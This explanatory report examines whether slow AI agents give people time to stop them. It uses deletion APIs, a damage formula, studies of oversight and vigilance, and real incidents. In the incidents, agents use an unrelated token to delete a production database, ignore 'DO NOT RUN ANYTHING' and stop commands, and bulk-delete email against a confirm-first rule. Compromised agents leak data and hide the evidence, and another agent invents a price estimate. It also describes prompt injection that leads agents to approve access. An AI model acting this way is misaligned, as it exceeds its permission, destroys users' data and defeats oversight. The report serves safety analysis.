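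A single action can also send a message to many people. Gmail's API sends a message to all the recipients in its To, Cc and Bcc fields, and so does the Send button. If one of the recipients is a mailing list, the list's software forwards the message to every subscriber. The agent sees one address for the list, and the screen or API request may not show how many subscribers it has.

### Confirmation boxes and their API counterparts

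Graphical interfaces often make large or destructive changes harder. Many tables let a user select only the rows on the current page. If a page shows 50 customers and each page takes three actions (select all, delete and confirm), deleting 10,000 customers takes 600 actions, or about 48 minutes at Astra's rate. That takes much longer than selecting every match at once, but far less than 52 hours.

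Confirmation boxes interrupt the user and may show how many objects the action will affect. For more serious deletions, some products require the user to type the object's name, which helps prevent people from clicking OK out of habit. AWS's web console does this for storage buckets, and the code-hosting service GitHub does it for repositories (projects and their files).

An agent can read the name from the screen and type it in one action, which adds about five seconds at Astra's pace. The extra step may still help, because a new screenshot gives the model a chance to detect the wrong name or an unexpectedly large number. It doesn't help if the agent batches its clicks on Delete and OK, because the agent then confirms before it sees the box. A hijacked agent may see the warning and continue, because the attacker wants the deletion to go through.

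API requests usually take effect without a confirmation step, but service providers offer several alternatives:

- **Restricted commands.** MySQL, another database program, has a safe-updates option for people who forget the WHERE clause. With the option on, a user can change rows only by giving their key values, which identify particular rows, or by setting a maximum number of rows. MySQL recommends it for beginners, and its other name is "i-am-a-dummy". It doesn't stop a command that has the wrong keys or a huge maximum.
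- **Dry runs.** A dry run tests a request without carrying it out. Tests differ in what they check. The DryRun option in AWS's service for renting virtual servers tests whether the caller has permission, so it wouldn't reveal that the agent had picked the wrong server. Gmail's batchDelete has no dry run at all, according to Muhammad, who advises developers to count the messages, inspect five at random and export a copy before deleting anything. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete rows inside a transaction, ask for a list of the deleted rows, and cancel the transaction if the list looks wrong.
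- **Conditional deletes.** A caller can give S3 an ETag, an identifier that changes when an object's contents change. S3 then deletes the object only if the ETag still matches. This protects a file that someone edited after the agent looked at it. It doesn't protect a file that the agent chose by mistake.
- **Deletion protection.** Owners of AWS databases can turn on a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete them. The agent needs another request to turn the setting off, and it can send that request if it has permission to change settings.

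A setting called MFA Delete is harder for an agent to get around. It applies to buckets in which S3 keeps old versions of each object. To delete a version permanently, the caller must include a code from an authentication device, and S3 rejects the whole request if the code is missing or wrong. An agent can't get the code on its own if a person keeps the device. But one request can list 1,000 versions, so the person should check the list before giving the agent a code.

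Typing a bucket's name, by contrast, requires only that the user can read the screen. Such obstacles make careless mistakes less likely, for people and perhaps for agents, but do little to limit what a determined agent can do.

### From clicking to scripts

An agent that starts out clicking can often switch to code. On an ordinary desktop, it can open a terminal, type a command that deletes a folder or contacts an API, and press Enter. Agents can enter a long text in one action, so a 50-line script may take no more actions than a search term. If opening the terminal, typing and pressing Enter take four actions, Astra needs about 19 seconds at its average rate, perhaps more for a long script. How fast the command or script then runs depends on the computer and the service.

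An agent can also make many changes with one action through a web browser. Most browsers have a developer console, where a programmer can run code on the current page. The agent can enter a loop there that clicks every Delete button in turn, or one that sends the same requests the buttons send. The requests carry the user's login, so the agent may not need an API key (a password for programs). A company that never gave the agent API access could still receive thousands of requests from it.

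Spreadsheets are a third route, because many can run macros, which are small programs stored with the document. Google Sheets has a scripting tool that can read a column of addresses and send an email to each one. An agent with permission only to edit spreadsheets and send mail could use the tool to email every customer on a list.

Products that combine clicking with code make it hard to classify agents by interface. Zhang and colleagues describe software that lets an agent request a task, such as generating a financial report for two dates, with one API call. The software then carries out the task by operating the menus of an older program. They also imagine a bank that checks a customer's credit score through an API and then updates its customer records on the screen if no suitable API exists.

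A company that relies on slow clicking to limit damage should check whether its agent can run code. It can remove the terminal, disable the browser's developer console and block macros, though the agent can still use "select all" and delete folders. Some products also give the model code tools, as OpenAI's recommended setup for Astra does, so the company would have to turn those off too.

### Size and recoverability

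The table compares some of these operations. For the screen operations, "action" means the final click, after the agent has made its selection.

| Operation | Interface | Objects per action | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one customer in Chargebee | Screen or API | One customer, with subscriptions and invoices | No |
| S3 DeleteObjects | API | Up to 1,000 | Yes, if the bucket keeps versions and the request doesn't name a specific version |
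| Gmail batchDelete | API | Up to 1,000, according to Muhammad | No, according to Muhammad |
| Delete all search matches in Gmail | Screen | Every matching conversation | Yes, from the trash for 30 days |
| Salesforce bulk delete | API | Millions per job | Yes, until someone empties the recycle bin |
| Salesforce hardDelete | API | Millions per job | Not from the recycle bin |
| PostgreSQL DELETE without a condition | Command line or script | Every row in the table | Until the transaction is final, then only from a backup |
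| Delete a top-level folder | Screen, API or command line | Everything in the folder | Usually on the screen, often not from the command line |
| Import a spreadsheet over existing records | Screen or API | Every row in the file | Only with a change history or an earlier copy |
| Send to a mailing list | Screen or API | Every subscriber | No |
| Make a payment | Screen or API | One payment of any amount | Depends on the payment method and the recipient |

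The size of an operation doesn't determine whether it can be undone. In an S3 bucket that keeps versions, an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the object, and deleting the marker restores it. A request that names a specific version deletes that version permanently, and AWS requires a separate permission for it. An agent without that permission can hide a thousand objects per request but can't destroy their contents.

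The interface makes some difference to recoverability. Gmail's ordinary Delete button moves messages to the trash, while an API agent with full access to the mailbox can erase them immediately. But an API agent can also move up to 1,000 messages to the trash with one batchModify request, according to Muhammad, and that needs a narrower permission than batchDelete. A developer who grants only the narrower permission gets recoverable bulk deletion without making the agent work through a screen.

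In the seven-action Gmail deletion, the size of each action matters far more than the agent's speed. Slowing the agent tenfold would stretch the deletion from about half a minute to five and a half minutes. Restricting it to one message per action would require thousands of actions, which would take hours even at full speed.

The number of objects an action affects doesn't fully measure its size either. A $500,000 payment can take one click or API request, just as a $50 payment can. An agent can also publish a confidential document in one post, and readers can copy it before anyone takes it down. Working through a screen may delay the payment or the post by a few seconds, but it doesn't make either smaller or easier to reverse.

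## Does a slow agent give people time to stop it?

An agent that changes one object at a time can still change many before anyone stops it. The number depends on how fast the agent works and on who or what is monitoring it.

### A formula for the damage

Suppose an agent goes wrong while it has access to *N* objects, such as customer records. Each harmful action changes *b* objects, the agent performs *r* harmful actions a second, and the stopping time is *T* seconds. If the first harmful action comes at time zero and the others follow at even intervals, the number of damaged objects is

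$$D = \min\bigl(N,\; b \times (1 + \lfloor r \times T \rfloor)\bigr).$$

The half-brackets round *r* × *T* down to a whole number, and the minimum caps the total at the number of objects in reach. This simplified model is for illustration and doesn't come from the research literature.

The 1 in the formula stands for the first harmful action, which damages *b* objects even if someone stops the agent immediately afterwards. Slowing the agent down delays later harmful actions but doesn't prevent the first.

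The table applies the formula to an agent that can reach 50,000 records, for four different stopping times.

| How the agent deletes | 1 second | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time by screen, 0.05 a second | 1 | 4 | 31 | 1,441 |
| One at a time by API, 0.4 a second | 1 | 25 | 241 | 11,521 |
| Script, 480 a second | 481 | 28,801 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Batches of 1,000 by API, 0.4 calls a second | 1,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

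The screen rate is a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, assuming four actions per deletion. The single-call API rate is Claude Sonnet's in Reflex's test, and the script's rate comes from a real deletion of 48,000 files.

If a person takes ten minutes to stop the agent, the slow screen agent deletes 31 records in that time. The script deletes all 50,000 in 104 seconds and the batches take about two minutes, so both finish before the person can stop them. The screen agent would need more than eleven days to delete them all.

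Someone who leaves an agent running overnight probably won't stop it within ten minutes. In eight hours the screen agent deletes 1,441 records. That is under 3% of 50,000, but a company with 1,000 customers would lose all its customer records.

An agent working through a screen may delete records more slowly than this. In Reflex's test, Claude Sonnet took 0.05 steps a second. If each deletion took four steps, the agent would delete 0.0125 records a second, or about 8 in ten minutes and about 360 in eight hours.

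The formula also gives every object the same weight, even though losing a test account does no harm and losing the record of a company's largest customer could do more harm than losing the other 49,999 records.

### Attention fades on a long watch

The rest of this question concerns *T*. Psychologists have long studied how well people watch for rare events. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this work back to laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1948. The longer people watched, the less likely they were to detect a brief target, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Watchers may get worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may want more evidence before they report one.

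*Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, places most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which concerns air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. After a loss of that size, a supervisor could still catch most of what they could catch at the start.

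Rare errors are probably a bigger problem. People miss rare targets more often than frequent ones and respond to them more slowly, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. One of its examples is the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, in which a slow response to a stop signal let a train travel another 600 metres, into the path of an oncoming one.

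Automation complacency is when a person checks an automated system too seldom and misses its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that this is more likely when the system rarely fails. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working by hand. If this carries over to agents, more reliable agents will make fewer mistakes, but people will take longer to stop each mistake.

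Results from experiments in which people watched a display for brief signals may not carry over exactly to people watching an agent. A deleted customer list is easier to recognise than a brief signal, but the people in the experiments had the job of watching, while an agent's user usually has something else to do.

### Do people watch agents at all?

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who use agents daily to describe their most recent waits for an agent. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One of them saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But 11 also reported switching to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

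The researchers then logged what 16 people did while an agent built a web application or generated a video. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. They also spent some of the remaining time not watching the agent, because they could pick up a phone or switch to another program.

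These waits were short and took place in a study session with a facilitator present. An agent that takes 17 minutes to process a few reviews, as Reflex's screen agent did, would probably hold people's attention for a smaller share of the time. Pu and colleagues cite a long-standing design guideline that users lose attention after a delay of about ten seconds, and Reflex's agent took about 19 seconds for each step.

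What the agent displays also matters. People switched away much more in the video task, where they saw little but a spinner, than in the programming task, where they could see code and the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers also tested Sidecar, a side panel that listed decisions the agent had made and let users chat about the task. With Sidecar, participants left the tab in 7 of 63 waits, and six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. The waits were about as long as before, so a better display can keep people watching without any change in speed.

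*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people supervising Magentic-UI, a screen-operating agent that shows its browser live and lets users take over at any point. Twelve participants ran three tasks at once. Eight said they wanted to do something else while the agent ran, which the researchers attribute largely to its slowness. This is the most direct evidence that slowness leads supervisors to stop watching, but it is based on what participants said they wanted, and their instructions already encouraged multitasking.

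Confidence has a similar effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide what agents may do, reports that practitioners supervise an agent less as they come to trust it. One told the researchers that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using it. A person who has to watch every click of a 17-minute task could do the task sooner alone.

### Watching without noticing

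A supervisor who stays at the screen may still miss the error. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent often couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Of the six participants who received such an answer, three noticed. One participant noticed another hidden assumption, that the family lived outside the state, only because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

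The researchers later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The display can therefore help people stop an agent sooner only when they notice its error.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that supervision helps. Dark patterns are deceptive designs, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and, for another eight, oversaw recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. They could pause a recording to simulate a confirmation request, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or reject them by skipping it.

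People supervising an agent often did better than people working alone. For example, they avoided bad defaults 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those working alone. Tang and colleagues write that results improved in 14 of 16 tasks, but by the rates they list, results improved in ten, stayed the same in four and declined in two. Each rate is based on only about a dozen people.

Participants achieved this without understanding the page better. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, because they looked only where the agent was working. It helped that they were willing to end the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions, and this habit is useful for a supervisor with a stop button.

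Eight participants also said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. This supports the idea that a slower agent is easier to supervise. However, the study used recordings partly to avoid long waits, so it provides little evidence on whether the same people would have sat through the agent's normal delays.

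### Errors that look like success

Supervision is weakest when nothing visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

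Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who recognised a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair, so it isn't clear how much looking longer helped.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. When silent defects came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the figures could change a good deal in a larger study.

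Malicious behaviour is even harder to spot. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with chat-style agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One email agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

With a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants perceived a problem. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. The other three-quarters reported nothing odd. They had time to read the agent's output and accepted it, so a slower agent would hardly have helped them.

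Most of the average damage comes from cases where nobody notices the agent's mistake for hours. Suppose a supervisor stops the slow screen agent after ten minutes in half of all cases, and in the other half nobody notices for eight hours. The losses are 31 and 1,441 records, an average of 736. Catching more of the missed cases would lower that average far more than cutting the ten minutes to one, which would lower it only to about 723.

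### How often do users interrupt agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how often users interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in ordinary use rather than in the artificial situations of laboratory studies. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

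Full automatic approval, in which Claude acts without asking, was also more common among experienced users, rising from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking each action and instead stepping in when they see trouble. The rising interruption rate fits that interpretation. But the data don't show how many uninterrupted turns contained errors, or how long people took to react when they did interrupt.

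Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can therefore stop an agent out of impatience, whether or not it is doing harm.

If a user looks only at the end of a turn, a longer turn gives the agent time to do more. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At Claude Sonnet's 0.4 calls a second, an agent that went wrong at the start of such a turn could delete 19 records one by one. But by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for 1,081 deletions by API or 136 by screen. A script could delete far more records in the median turn.

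Most such damage might be repairable. On Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these estimates for single actions, and Anthropic can't see how the actions combine into longer sequences. Nearly half of the actions were also software work, and coding tools usually keep old versions of files.

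Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four ways they supervise agents: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Slowness mainly helps with monitoring. Limits can work at any speed, and a review at the end comes after the agent has finished acting.

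Many companies don't let agents run for long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention. If a person does check at that point, the agent can take at most ten harmful actions first, whatever its speed, though each could be a bulk operation.

### From watching to asking

OpenAI built continuous supervision into its ChatGPT agent, which had its own browser. A Watch Mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, VentureBeat reported. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, says this mode applied to sensitive tasks and that users could pause or stop the agent at any time.

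Watch Mode addressed the main weakness of slowness as a safeguard, because the agent could make little progress on a sensitive task after its user had left. But it could detect only inactivity, so an inattentive user who moved the mouse now and then while reading the news would presumably have counted as present.

OpenAI has since retired that agent, according to Spur, a company that sells customer-service software. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026 for longer jobs and asks the user before making a booking or payment. Microsoft's prerelease documentation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, similarly describes a screen-operating agent that contacts a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information.

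These designs suit people who don't want to sit and watch. But an agent that has misread its task may not recognise that it should ask, and a hijacked one is likely to avoid asking. Gong and colleagues' doubts about approval prompts seem justified. Of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files.

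When no prompt appears, the user has to notice the problem. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent advises people to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious, but most people in Li and colleagues' experiment suspected nothing.

### What a slow agent offers an attentive supervisor

A slow agent gives people time to stop it when somebody is paying attention. If each step takes 19 seconds, a supervisor can read the page, compare it with the instructions and press stop before the next click. A script that makes 480 deletions a second removes about 480 records in the second or so it takes a person to recognise that anything has happened. Pu and colleagues also cite research in which deliberate slowdowns made people reflect more and rely less on automation.

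The supervisor doesn't need to watch continuously. Someone who checks the slow screen agent once an hour, recognises the problem and stops the agent at once would lose at most 181 records.

The person also has to understand what they see and be able to act on it. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight requires people to know what the system can do, see its actions, have control over it, and intervene in time. A slow agent gives them more time to intervene and, if the screen is visible, is easier to follow. But a supervisor may still not know which customers the agent was supposed to delete, and a night-shift employee may still lack permission to revoke its access.

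### When slowness drives people away

A slower agent may have a longer stopping time *T* because its user gets bored and leaves. The formula omits this effect, since *r* and *T* are independent in it. For long runs the damage is roughly *b* × *r* × *T*, so making an agent eight times slower reduces the damage only if *T* grows by less than a factor of eight.

Suppose a user watches an API agent that deletes 0.4 records a second and stops it after a minute, when it has deleted 25 records. A screen agent doing the same job at 0.05 deletions a second also deletes 25 if the user takes eight minutes to stop it. If the user goes to lunch and stops it an hour later, it has deleted 181, about seven times as many as the API agent.

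Nobody seems to have measured whether a slow agent gives people time to stop it. Pu and colleagues compared two interfaces, Tang and colleagues compared working alone with supervising, and Dissanayake and colleagues compared kinds of defect. None ran the same agent at different speeds and timed how long people took to stop it. There is good evidence that people leave slow agents unattended, but it doesn't show whether they stay away long enough to cancel the benefit of the extra time.

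Whether a slow agent gives people time to stop it probably depends on the job. A person booking a flight may wait a few minutes and watch, because the agent is about to spend their money. A company that hands an agent 10,000 records to clean up expects it to run for hours or days, and nobody will watch the whole run.

### Slow errors and automatic alarms

Many companies use software to watch for unusual activity, and this can let a slow agent do more damage than a fast one. Suppose an alarm blocks any account that deletes more than 100 records in a minute. A script deleting 480 records a second passes that limit in about a fifth of a second. If the block takes effect one second after the first deletion, the script deletes 481 records. The screen agent deletes three a minute and never sets off the alarm. If nobody notices for eight hours overnight, it deletes 1,441.

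So the slow agent can do three times as much damage as the script. Scripts are still dangerous, because many services have no such alarm and a block may arrive too late. But an alarm based on speed leaves slow errors to human supervisors, who are bad at spotting rare ones. A company could set a lower threshold, but three deletions a minute may be normal for a busy employee. A cumulative cap, which limits the total number of deletions however long they take, would work better here.

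Slow damage is also easy to mistake for ordinary work. If an agent wrongly deletes 180 customer accounts an hour while making correct deletions too, each complaint may look isolated, and support staff could restore several accounts before anyone suspects the agent. By contrast, losing the whole customer database at once may take down the company's website, and somebody will investigate.

### A few valuable actions

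A hijacker can choose which objects an agent damages, whereas an honest mistake usually damages whatever comes next. Suppose ten of a company's 50,000 customers provide half its revenue. An agent that deletes 31 customers at random has less than a 1% chance of deleting any of those ten. An agent following an attacker's instructions could delete all ten in three minutes at the slow screen rate, if it could find them as quickly as any other record.

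An attacker often needs only one action from the agent, such as making a payment or changing an account's recovery address. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines how prompt injection leads browser agents to authorise access that their tasks don't require, which can take a single click on "Approve".

Once an agent has clicked to give an outside program access to a mailbox, the agent's speed no longer matters. The program can call the mail service's API at its own pace, and it may keep its access after the user closes the agent. The user then has to find and revoke the permission as well. A slow agent offers little protection here unless somebody notices the bad decision before the click.

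### Monitors that act within seconds

An automated monitor can check every action without lapses in attention, and it can make better use of a slow agent's pauses than a person can. Monitors of this kind already exist for other purposes. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) presents NightWatch, a program that follows the screen while an agent's model is thinking. It is designed to help agents finish tasks on screens that change, so its results aren't a test of safety.

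In one colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. In another case, a new alarm appeared on a server dashboard about a second after the agent began reasoning about the old screen, and NightWatch cancelled that reasoning so the agent could restart from the updated screen.

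A safety monitor could use the same few seconds to check whether a proposed deletion fits the user's instructions. Blocking the click would prevent the first harmful action, which stopping the agent afterwards can't do. The agent doesn't strictly have to be slow, because the monitor could also hold a script or batch until the check finished. But checking each action before it runs would add little time to a 15-second step, while it would slow a script enormously.

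Slowness still helps if a monitor can only react after an action. Stopping either model-paced agent in the table within one second limits the loss to one record. In that time, the script would delete 481 records and the batch agent 1,000. A fast monitor helps most when each action also affects few records.

The monitor has to recognise the error, which may be no easier for software than for people. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent made without telling its user, such as filling a gap in the instructions or departing from them, and can point to the evidence. A monitor that looked only for large deletions would miss an agent that changed one bank account number without saying so.

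Slowness protects best when an agent repeats a clumsy error in small changes, and a person checks regularly or a monitor recognises the problem. The screen agent in the table loses four records if it is stopped after a minute, but 1,441 if it runs overnight with no monitor. Slowness gives little protection against a hijacker who wants one payment, because the agent's first click is enough to make it.

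## What do real accidents show about speed?

Agents have already deleted databases, files and email by mistake, and some have run up large bills. Victims or journalists have described several of these accidents in enough detail to work out how much each action changed, how long the harm went on, and whether a slower agent would have done less damage.

### One request deletes a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6.

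In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent that was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an API key, which Railway calls a token, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

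Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so he restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

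On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

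The agent deleted the volume with a single request, so it would have done the same damage even if each action had taken an hour. In the damage formula, *b* covers everything in reach, so the action rate and stopping time don't affect the total. A slower agent would have spent longer looking for a token, and somebody watching could have stopped it then, but Crane doesn't describe anyone watching.

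The choice of interface mattered for a reason unrelated to speed. Railway's dashboard held volume deletions for 48 hours, while its API deleted volumes at once. Another customer had discovered this eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, but that Railway would have emailed a link to restore the volume if it had been deleted on the dashboard. If Cursor's agent had deleted PocketOS's volume through the dashboard, Crane could have restored it the same day, however fast the agent clicked.

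Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, and it now delays deleting backups too. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one restricted to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token that Crane wanted for web domains gave the agent access to his entire account.

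### Scripts that outrun everyone

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, so the main evidence is one person's account, which TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and other news articles repeated.

The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent was supposed to work only on copies. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test copy, which contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted live files as well. It deleted about 55,550 files in all, of which about 7,300 were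 meant to be deleted.

It also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, which programmers normally use to restore earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files' contents. A copy on another computer would have survived, and many Reddit users mocked the developer for not having one. It isn't clear how many files the developer recovered, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*.

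The clean-up deleted about 470 live files a second over 103 seconds. An agent that decided on each deletion separately, at the 0.4 calls a second that Claude Sonnet made in Reflex's test, would have deleted 42 files in that time. It would have needed more than 33 hours to delete as many as the clean-up did.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of going slowly, because an agent without a script would probably have deleted whole folders. If each junction led to a different folder and the agent removed one folder per call, it would have finished in about 26 minutes. The developer might still have noticed in that time, and the model would have had up to 614 chances to see that it was deleting live files. It did recognise the problem at some point, and told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

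At the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India, a person stopped a deletion partway through. On 19 July 2026, Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the society's project to document ancient inscriptions, was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache. *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, an account on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, traces the accident to a mistake with quotation marks. The agent wrote a command that should have inserted the name of each cache folder into a deletion instruction. The mistake left the name blank, so the command began deleting everything on the system. The agent was working in a Linux system with access to the computer's Windows drives, and the command deleted files there too.

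The agent noticed and tried to stop the process. A safety classifier, a program that screens the agent's actions, blocked the agent twice because it classified the attempts as interference with running work. Udaya shut the Linux system down himself after about four minutes. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. Recovery software could list the missing files' names, but the solid-state drive had already erased their contents.

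Stopping the deletion sooner would have saved files in this case, because it was still running when Udaya ended it. The agent issued only one command, and the computer then deleted files for four minutes, so a slower agent would have done the same damage.

The developer Sebastien Guillemot also stopped a deletion, but too late to save his home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude was testing whether a clean-up script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, and the test correctly identified the home directory as one. The next step, meant to tidy up after the test, used the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version histories, session logs and other records.

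### Agents that keep going

In each of the cases above, a single decision by the model caused all the damage. Some agents instead do harm through a long series of actions, and slowing them down can significantly reduce that harm.

Alfred Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An unnamed financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. Churchill doesn't say who noticed the problem or how they stopped it.

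Each call cost only about $3, so the agent had to make many calls to do serious financial harm. It averaged at least 4.2 calls a second, ten times Claude Sonnet's pace in Reflex's test and four times Claude Haiku's. The agent probably sent several calls for each decision, which fits Churchill's description of every attempt as another burst of paid calls. At Claude Sonnet's pace, it would have made 1,440 calls in an hour and spent about $4,800.

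But unlike a deletion, which finishes when there is nothing left to delete, an agent stuck in a retry loop can keep spending for as long as somebody pays the bill. At 0.4 calls a second, a slow agent would take about ten and a half hours to make 15,000 calls, so one that got stuck in the evening could run up the same $50,000 by morning. Churchill observes that a billing dashboard can't stop an agent, which is a problem at either speed unless someone is watching the dashboard.

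In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research in Meta's superintelligence group, gave an autonomous agent access to her Gmail account. The agent, OpenClaw, was running on a Mac mini. TechRadar reported that she had first tried it on a small test inbox, where it behaved as she wanted. In her real inbox, she saw it begin deleting and archiving emails in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting.

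Yue said that the agent had lost this instruction during context compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Compaction shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read at once, and details can be lost. A full inbox gives an agent far more to read than a test inbox, which may be why the trial run didn't expose the problem.

She told the agent to stop several times, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she described running to her Mac mini as though she were defusing a bomb. She noticed the problem quickly, but halting the agent took as long as she needed to reach the computer.

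A slower agent would almost certainly have done less harm here. If Yue needed two minutes to reach the machine, an agent deleting one email at a time would have removed 49 by then at Claude Sonnet's API pace, or 7 at the slow screen rate of 0.05 a second. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the actual number in the hundreds. (The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete emails, but Yue said she watched the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox.) If the agent only moved the emails to the trash, she could have restored them.

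Even working through the screen, an agent could have used Gmail's "select all" to clear the inbox in about half a minute, while Yue was still on her way to the computer.

A stop button that worked from her phone would have helped however fast the agent was acting. A typed request to stop works only if the model obeys it, and models sometimes don't. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. At the Mythic Society, other software kept the agent from stopping the deletion. In each of these cases, a person or an agent had noticed the problem but couldn't stop it immediately.

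### A dozen eggs

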